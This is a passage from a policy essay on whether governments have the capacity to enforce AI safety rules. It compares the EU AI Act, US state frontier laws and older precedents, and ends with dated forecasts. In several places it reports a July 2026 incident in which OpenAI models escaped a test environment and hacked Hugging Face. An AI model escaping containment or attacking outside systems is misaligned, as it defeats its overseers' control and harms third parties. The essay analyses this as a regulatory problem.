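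Information on staffing is even scarcer. The Act requires authorities to have adequate money, staff and infrastructure, and Viola, a senior Commission official, wrote to governments telling them to report these resources by August 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the answers, so the number of countries that had staffed their authorities by late 2026 is unclear.

### What the EU took out of national hands

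The European Commission alone enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), so supervision of the most capable models has never depended on national authorities. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

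Amendments that took effect in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several fields, including AI used by police, border officials, courts and banks, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Companies under the AI Office's exclusive supervision must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems directly to it, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes. A developer therefore notifies one office instead of up to 27.

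The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay gives slow governments time to prepare, but countries that were ready on time have to wait for the others, and people go without the protection in the meantime.

Centralising the work doesn't guarantee enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for frontier models had 36 people. Days later, the AI Office announced another 38 staff, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that put the safety unit at only about 40, so many of the new staff may have gone elsewhere or not yet started. Even 40 specialists in one place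 can probably do more than the same people spread over 27 countries, with one or two in each.

### A law that took twenty years and a law nobody used

The United States had a similar problem with driving licences. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress wanted every state to check applicants' identities more carefully and issue cards that were harder to forge. It couldn't order states to do this, so the REAL ID Act of 2005 barred federal agencies from accepting cards that didn't meet the new standards for purposes such as boarding a flight. A state could still refuse, but its residents would then have trouble flying.

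States originally had until May 2008 to comply with the REAL ID Act. About half of them passed laws or resolutions against it, objecting to its cost and to what they saw as a national identity card. The federal government repeatedly postponed enforcement, since turning away millions of travellers would have been very unpopular. By 2020 it had certified all 50 states as compliant, but many people still had old cards. Airport enforcement began on 7 May 2025, almost 20 years after the Act became law. Even then, officers let people without an accepted card fly after extra checks.

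REAL ID eventually produced consistent practice, which few of the voluntary schemes have done. The federal government certified how states issued licences, and an airport officer can recognise a compliant card at a glance, in most states by a gold or black star. An AI inspection has no equivalent mark to look for. REAL ID also took twenty years, which is far too slow for AI. States were slow partly because Congress covered only a small share of the cost.

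Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 failed for a different reason. It created a detailed legal procedure for federal agencies to share data with other governments and universities. Users needed accreditation, and each project needed a formal agreement that met a list of principles. But no agency had to share anything. In September 2026 the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting noted that no data had been shared under the Act. A statutory review attributed this to the Act's complexity and prescriptive design.

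At the same meeting, ministers discussed the Credential Protection Register, which states join voluntarily. It stops people from using stolen passports and driving licences to prove their identity, and had blocked more than 830,000 fraudulent requests since 2022. Its success suggests that a government with few specialists is more likely to use a ready-made service than a procedure it has to work through for every project. It doesn't prove that voluntary schemes are better, because the register does a much simpler job than the Act.

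### Which kind of capacity is missing?

A government can have one kind of capacity and lack another. For AI oversight, the most important kinds are legal powers, technical staff, access to AI systems for testing, and the skill to buy AI well.

A legislature can create legal powers quickly once it agrees on them, and they require few resources until somebody uses them. But they still have gaps. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the EU could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

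Technical staff are harder to provide. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* arrives at its total by including regulators of products such as toys, lifts and medical devices that may contain AI. One is Greece's recycling agency. Under certain conditions, these bodies can demand the source code of a high-risk system, which CMS doubts that most of them could interpret. If each hired a single AI specialist, Europe would need 2,000, whereas a shared team of five in every country would need 135. (CMS also says that all member countries met their duty to name authorities, which is hard to square with the Commission's list.)

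A regulator has testing access if it can run a model, see the developer's results and pay for the computing power to check them. Without that access, it has to rely on what the company reports. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, signatories complained that the most demanding duties on frontier developers still depend on the developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

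Procurement skill matters because governments also choose the AI systems that their own hospitals, schools and police use. Ontario tested AI scribes and had the legal power to reject inaccurate ones, but still approved them.

Readiness surveys rarely measure all four. The European trackers mostly record legal appointments. In the United States, the nonprofit Code for America assessed every state in 2025 on leadership and governance, staff training and technical infrastructure, and placed New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Utah among the most advanced. But it mainly assessed whether states were ready to use AI themselves, so a state could do well and still have nobody able to check a frontier developer's safety tests.

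The parts of capacity also need different remedies. Money can pay for staff but can't give them the legal right to examine a model, and a new legal power is of little use to an agency without staff to exercise it. Race to the Top and the American cybersecurity grants showed that it is hard to build lasting expertise with temporary funding.

### Does pooling expertise help?

The best evidence comes from banking, where researchers can compare central and local supervisors applying the same rules. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors were more lenient mainly because they gave more weight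 to the local economy, but differences in resources also explained part of the gap.

Europe went further in 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest banks in the euro area. Haselmann, Singla and Vig, in *Supranational Supervision*, found that national supervisors had favoured larger banks and that the ECB treated banks more equally. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same company than banks under national supervision did. But banks' risk models became less informative under the ECB, and some risky lending moved to smaller banks that it didn't supervise directly.

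A lead regulator can therefore make practice more consistent, at least for large companies that operate in many places. Frontier developers fit that description better than the thousands of employers that labour inspectors visit. The GDPR shows the risk of choosing the lead regulator by where a company is based, since one national authority can then delay cases that affect other member countries.

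Joint procurement can give weak governments the same products as strong ones, but those governments still have to use them well. The European Commission negotiated Covid-19 vaccine contracts for all 27 member countries, most of which began vaccinating within days of one another in December 2020. A year later, more than 80% of people in Portugal had completed their first course, compared with fewer than 30% in Bulgaria. Distrust of the vaccines explained much of the gap. A shared contract for AI software could similarly give every state the same safety features without ensuring that officials switch them on.

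In 2025, government AI institutes and agencies from countries including Singapore, the United Kingdom and Kenya tested AI agents together on a small scale. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack produces much the same result wherever it is run, so a country without its own laboratory can use another country's result. Results are less transferable when a test depends on local languages or laws. The 2025 tests were meant to improve testing methods, so they do not show whether poorer countries went on to supervise AI more effectively.

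The EU has the beginnings of a pooled system. A scientific panel can advise national authorities that ask for help. Each member country also has a representative on the European AI Board, and at a Board meeting in November 2026 they compared their experiences of market surveillance. If a national authority acts against an AI system and another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the action was justified. This procedure doesn't cover cases where an authority fails to act.

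## What does this record predict for AI safety rules?

Rules for a few frontier developers will probably produce similar practice even if only a few states adopt them, but rules for thousands of public agencies will probably produce similar documents and uneven practice. Much of the evidence for these forecasts comes from schools, privacy and labour law, so AI may turn out differently. Information due between 2027 and 2029 could prove most of these forecasts wrong.

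### How to sort the rules

Three questions account for much of the difference between the schemes that changed practice and those that didn't.

- **Who has to act?** A port official can check a tanker's ballast tanks in one visit, whereas labour inspectors have to choose among thousands of employers.
- **How much capacity does enforcement need?** One official can read a published safety plan, but testing a model takes specialists and computing power.
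- **Does one government's weakness harm the others?** A badly run school mostly harms its own pupils. A state that lets a company release a dangerous model may harm people everywhere.

### The best contributor and the weakest

Economists have studied the last question for decades. A public good benefits everyone, including people who didn't help to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists traditionally measured the amount of a public good by adding up everyone's contributions, and he described two other possibilities. If landowners each maintain part of the same sea wall, the lowest part determines how safe they all are (a weakest-link good). If several laboratories look for the same vaccine, only the best effort matters (a best-shot good).

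Suppose ten states try to detect a serious AI incident. Three each have a 0.9 probability of detecting it, the other seven each have a 0.3 probability, and the states' results are independent.

| Who is protected | Calculation | Chance of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if any state detects the incident | 1 − 0.1³ × 0.7⁷ | Above 0.999 |
| Only the states that detect it | (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.3) ÷ 10 | 0.48 on average |
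| No one, unless the weakest state detects it | Lowest of the ten | 0.3 |

The states are equally inconsistent in all three rows, but the inconsistency hardly matters in the top row and matters a great deal in the bottom one. The best use of money also differs. Raising one weak state from 0.3 to 0.9 would add less than 0.0001 to the top figure and raise the average to 0.54. The bottom figure would stay at 0.3 because six other states would still be at that level.

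Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods are less prone to neglect than ordinary public goods, and that best-shot goods are more prone to it. With a weakest-link good such as a sea wall, a landowner who lets his section crumble gets flooded too, and no neighbour can make up for it with a higher wall. With a best-shot good such as a vaccine, a laboratory can stop work and hope another finds it. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments with people, which they report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

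If some governments can't afford to contribute much to AI safety, others may contribute less too. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains that a player in a weakest-link game does best by matching the lowest contribution among the others. In such a game, a state that could detect 90% of incidents would gain nothing by doing so if its neighbours stayed at 30%, and might cut its budget.

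Rich states would then have a selfish reason to help poor ones. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) found in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* that reducing even one player's likely costs benefits all players. Their players don't know one another's costs, so any player might be the weakest. If seven states are known to be equally weak, as in the example, a donor would have to help all seven.

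With best-shot goods, the danger is that every other state leaves the work to California, though Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers California one of the two jurisdictions best able to make binding rules that affect frontier AI. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over the July hack of Hugging Face, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If the suit leads OpenAI to improve its safeguards, people in every other state will benefit without paying for the litigation.

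### Would the states miss the same incidents?

The top figure in the table depends heavily on the assumption that states miss incidents independently of one another. Under that assumption, the ten states together would miss only about one incident in 12,000. The seven weak states alone would together detect 92% of incidents (1 − 0.7⁷), although each misses 70%.

If the strong states all catch the same incidents, and the weak states catch only some of those, the chance of detecting an incident falls to 0.9, and adding more states of the same kind wouldn't raise it.

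Real states are probably closer to this second case, because they depend on reports from the same companies and have copied one another's definitions. California said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold in its frontier law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Illinois law might have missed it too, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, according to Latham & Watkins. But it also counts cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so the hack might have qualified on that ground.

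Matching definitions make compliance easier, but they also lead states to miss the same problems. A different source of information may add more than another state with the same law. California's attorney general did not need an incident report under the frontier law to investigate, and Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. Whistleblowers and victims can also supply information that a reporting form leaves out.

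### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | Who must act | Capacity needed | Can one weak government harm others? | Similar texts? | Similar practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocols | A few developers | Low | Rarely | Yes, among states that act | Yes for publishing, unclear for compliance |
| Incident reporting | A few developers | Medium | Rarely, if another state shares its reports | Mostly | Yes for companies' reports, no for states' responses |
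| Independent audits | A few developers and their auditors | High | Rarely, if the results are public | Slowly | Depends on the auditor |
| Pre-release testing | A few developers | Very high | Yes, if a developer can release an untested model there | No | No, because few governments will test |
| Public agencies' use of AI | Thousands of agencies | Medium, but needed everywhere | Sometimes, if agencies share data | Yes | No |

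**Published safety protocols** should be the most consistent. A developer has little reason to write one protocol for California and another for Illinois, and anyone can read what it publishes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws are already, in effect, a national compliance standard, because developers operate across the country. That is a strong reason to expect consistent protocols but a weak reason to expect consistent conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

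Companies will probably send much the same **incident report** to each state, by the shortest deadline. The states' responses will probably differ, depending on whether a state has somebody who can understand the report and is willing to pursue the company. The evidence for this prediction is moderately good, because the European privacy authorities had one law and responded very differently.

**Independent audits** depend on a small pool of qualified auditors. Formal adoption is a particularly poor guide to practice here. California passed two laws on AI audits in 2026, but Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither requires developers to have an audit. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other requires anyone who audits AI to join a register from 2029. A list of states with "AI audit laws" would include both California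 and Illinois, although only Illinois makes developers hire an auditor. Because one audit can serve every state, practice will probably vary more between auditors than between governments. Nobody has done these audits yet, so confidence in this prediction should be low.

**Pre-release testing** takes the most capacity, and few governments are likely to attempt it alone. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. California may go much further. Its officials recommended in November that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also want the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors.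 If California adopts these recommendations, the gap between states will grow.

States that don't test AI models can still benefit from testing elsewhere. If California's testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, users in Wyoming get the same corrected model. But if a developer can publish an untested model for download from another state or country, people everywhere are exposed to whatever the government with the weakest rules allows. One strong tester helps only if it can delay a release everywhere, or if developers choose to fix the flaws it finds.

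**Rules for public agencies** resemble the older cases most closely, and the evidence for this prediction is the strongest. Every government has its own departments, computer systems and habits, and no large company makes them uniform. Wealth and expertise don't guarantee good practice either. Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, writes that California's agencies reported no high-risk automated systems in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they should have reported the year before. Most failures harm the state's own residents, so the average in the ten-state example is the relevant figure. The exception is an agency with access to shared records, because a carelessly run system in one state could expose people in every state.

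### Does evidence from older fields apply to AI?

AI changes much faster than school standards or pensions. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and the hack it didn't cover happened in July. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI itself wanted the law strengthened. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The European Employment Strategy, with its yearly cycle, would have had time for one review in that period.

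Even California will struggle to keep up. Moses notes that its bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the hack that prompted it.

Other states then need time to copy the change. Illinois signed its frontier law just over nine months after California. If California revised its rules every January and the others took nine months to follow, their texts would match for only three months a year, even though every state was trying to keep up. The older evidence may therefore overstate how similar AI rules will be at any given moment, especially rules with detailed technical settings.

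Broad disclosure rules should go out of date more slowly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep pace with the technology. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) say that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late may leave people exposed. They see California's law as a way to gather evidence for better rules. But the hack shows that disclosure rules can go out of date too, because they need a threshold for what to disclose.

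However, the small number of developers should make consistent practice easier to achieve. A frontier law has to change what only a few companies do, whereas Race to the Top tried to change thousands of schools. The best older comparison is probably the European Central Bank's supervision of large banks.

AI developers would gain little by moving their headquarters to a state with lax rules, which may reduce the temptation for states to compete that way. The Illinois law covers any company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly within the state, so a company would have to give up its customers there to escape it. Companies have more to gain from choosing a location under European privacy law, which assigns a lead authority based on where a company has its main establishment. OpenAI's request for a stronger law also suggests that large developers don't always prefer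 the weakest regulator, though they may find strict rules easier to afford than their smaller rivals do.

Evaluation skills are scarcer than the skills earlier programmes needed. States with school grants could recruit from a large profession, yet the early grant winners still struggled to hire. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California, and smaller states may have nobody. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do, even though California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If fifty states tried to hire evaluators at once, they might mostly hire them away from each other, so pooled testing would make better use of the same people.

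The older record is a good guide to rules for public agencies but only a partial guide to rules for frontier AI. Company practice is easier to align than the record suggests because there are few frontier developers, but rapid change and a shortage of evaluators make government practice harder to align.

### The case for leaving differences in place

Supporters of state-level rules see variation as a way to learn. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls the state a "test bed" for governing frontier models, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law partly because disclosure leaves room for experiment. If Illinois requires audits and California doesn't, legislators elsewhere could wait to see which approach works better.

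That comparison won't reveal much, because the same developers operate in both states. If the Illinois audit leads a company to improve its safety, it will be safer in California too, and the two states will look the same. The British school comparison worked because Welsh and English pupils attended different schools. Governments could learn more by comparing public agencies, since each has its own staff and systems, but only if somebody measures the results in the same way.

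People in different places may also want different things. Residents of one state may accept facial recognition at the licence office while residents of a neighbouring state object to it. That is a good reason for different rules when the effects stay within the state, but not for letting one state accept a risk of catastrophe for everyone else.

The third argument for variation is that it insures against a bad national rule. Suppose any rule has a 20% chance of missing a new danger, and ten states would make their mistakes independently.

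| | One national rule | Ten state rules |
|---|---|---|
| One good rule protects everyone | 20% chance of failure | About one in ten million |
| Each rule protects only its own state | 20% chance that all ten states are exposed | Two of the ten states exposed on average |
| One bad rule exposes everyone | 20% chance of failure | 89% chance of failure |

Variation among states protects well against failure for best-shot goods but is harmful for weakest-link goods. In the table's middle row, an average of two states are exposed whether states set separate rules or share a national one, but a national rule exposes either all ten or none. The table assumes that states choose their rules independently. If all ten copied California's definition, they would have roughly the same 20% chance of failing together as under a single national rule.

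For frontier developers, this supports a federal minimum standard that states can exceed, which would keep some of that insurance while protecting every state. For public agencies, states could reasonably choose different safeguards, as long as they record their uses of AI and their failures in a form others can compare.

### What would prove the predictions wrong?

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to be right.

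| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Each large developer will use one safety protocol in California, New York and Illinois | 90% | By July 2028, two or more developers have published protocols with different risk limits for different states |
| Developers will report much the same incidents to each state | 70% | By July 2029, official figures for 2028 show at least ten incidents in one of the three states and fewer than half as many in another |
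| States will rarely punish developers for failing to report | 75% | By the end of 2029, at least two of the three states have each penalised a developer for it |
| Few states will require yearly independent audits | 75% | By the end of 2029, five or more states require them |
| The first Illinois audits will use different methods | 65% | By July 2029, all the published reports follow one common method |
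| Few states will test frontier models before release | 85% | By the end of 2028, three or more states have done so with their own staff or contractors |
| California will move further ahead of New York and Illinois | 65% | By January 2029, California has no binding safety standard or test that both of the others lack |
| Australian agencies' practice will remain uneven despite shared principles | 85% | By the end of 2028, a common audit of at least five governments finds less than 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest share of AI systems assessed for risk |

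Two sets of official figures should help test the incident predictions. From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports, according to the Reason Foundation. Illinois must publish its first yearly report by 1 January 2029, according to a summary of the law by the technology distributor Carahsoft (2026). Because California's summaries are anonymised, researchers may be able to compare only the totals. Differences in how the states count incidents could then be mistaken for differences in what companies report.

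The Australian threshold has to allow a wide margin because samples vary by chance. Even if five governments had each assessed exactly half their systems, the highest and lowest results from auditing 40 systems per government would typically differ by about 18 percentage points.

A federal law that overrode the state frontier laws would make most of these tests impossible without refuting the predictions. The Australian test depends on auditors agreeing to use the same checklist. If they haven't agreed by the end of 2028, that prediction will be untested and should not count as correct.
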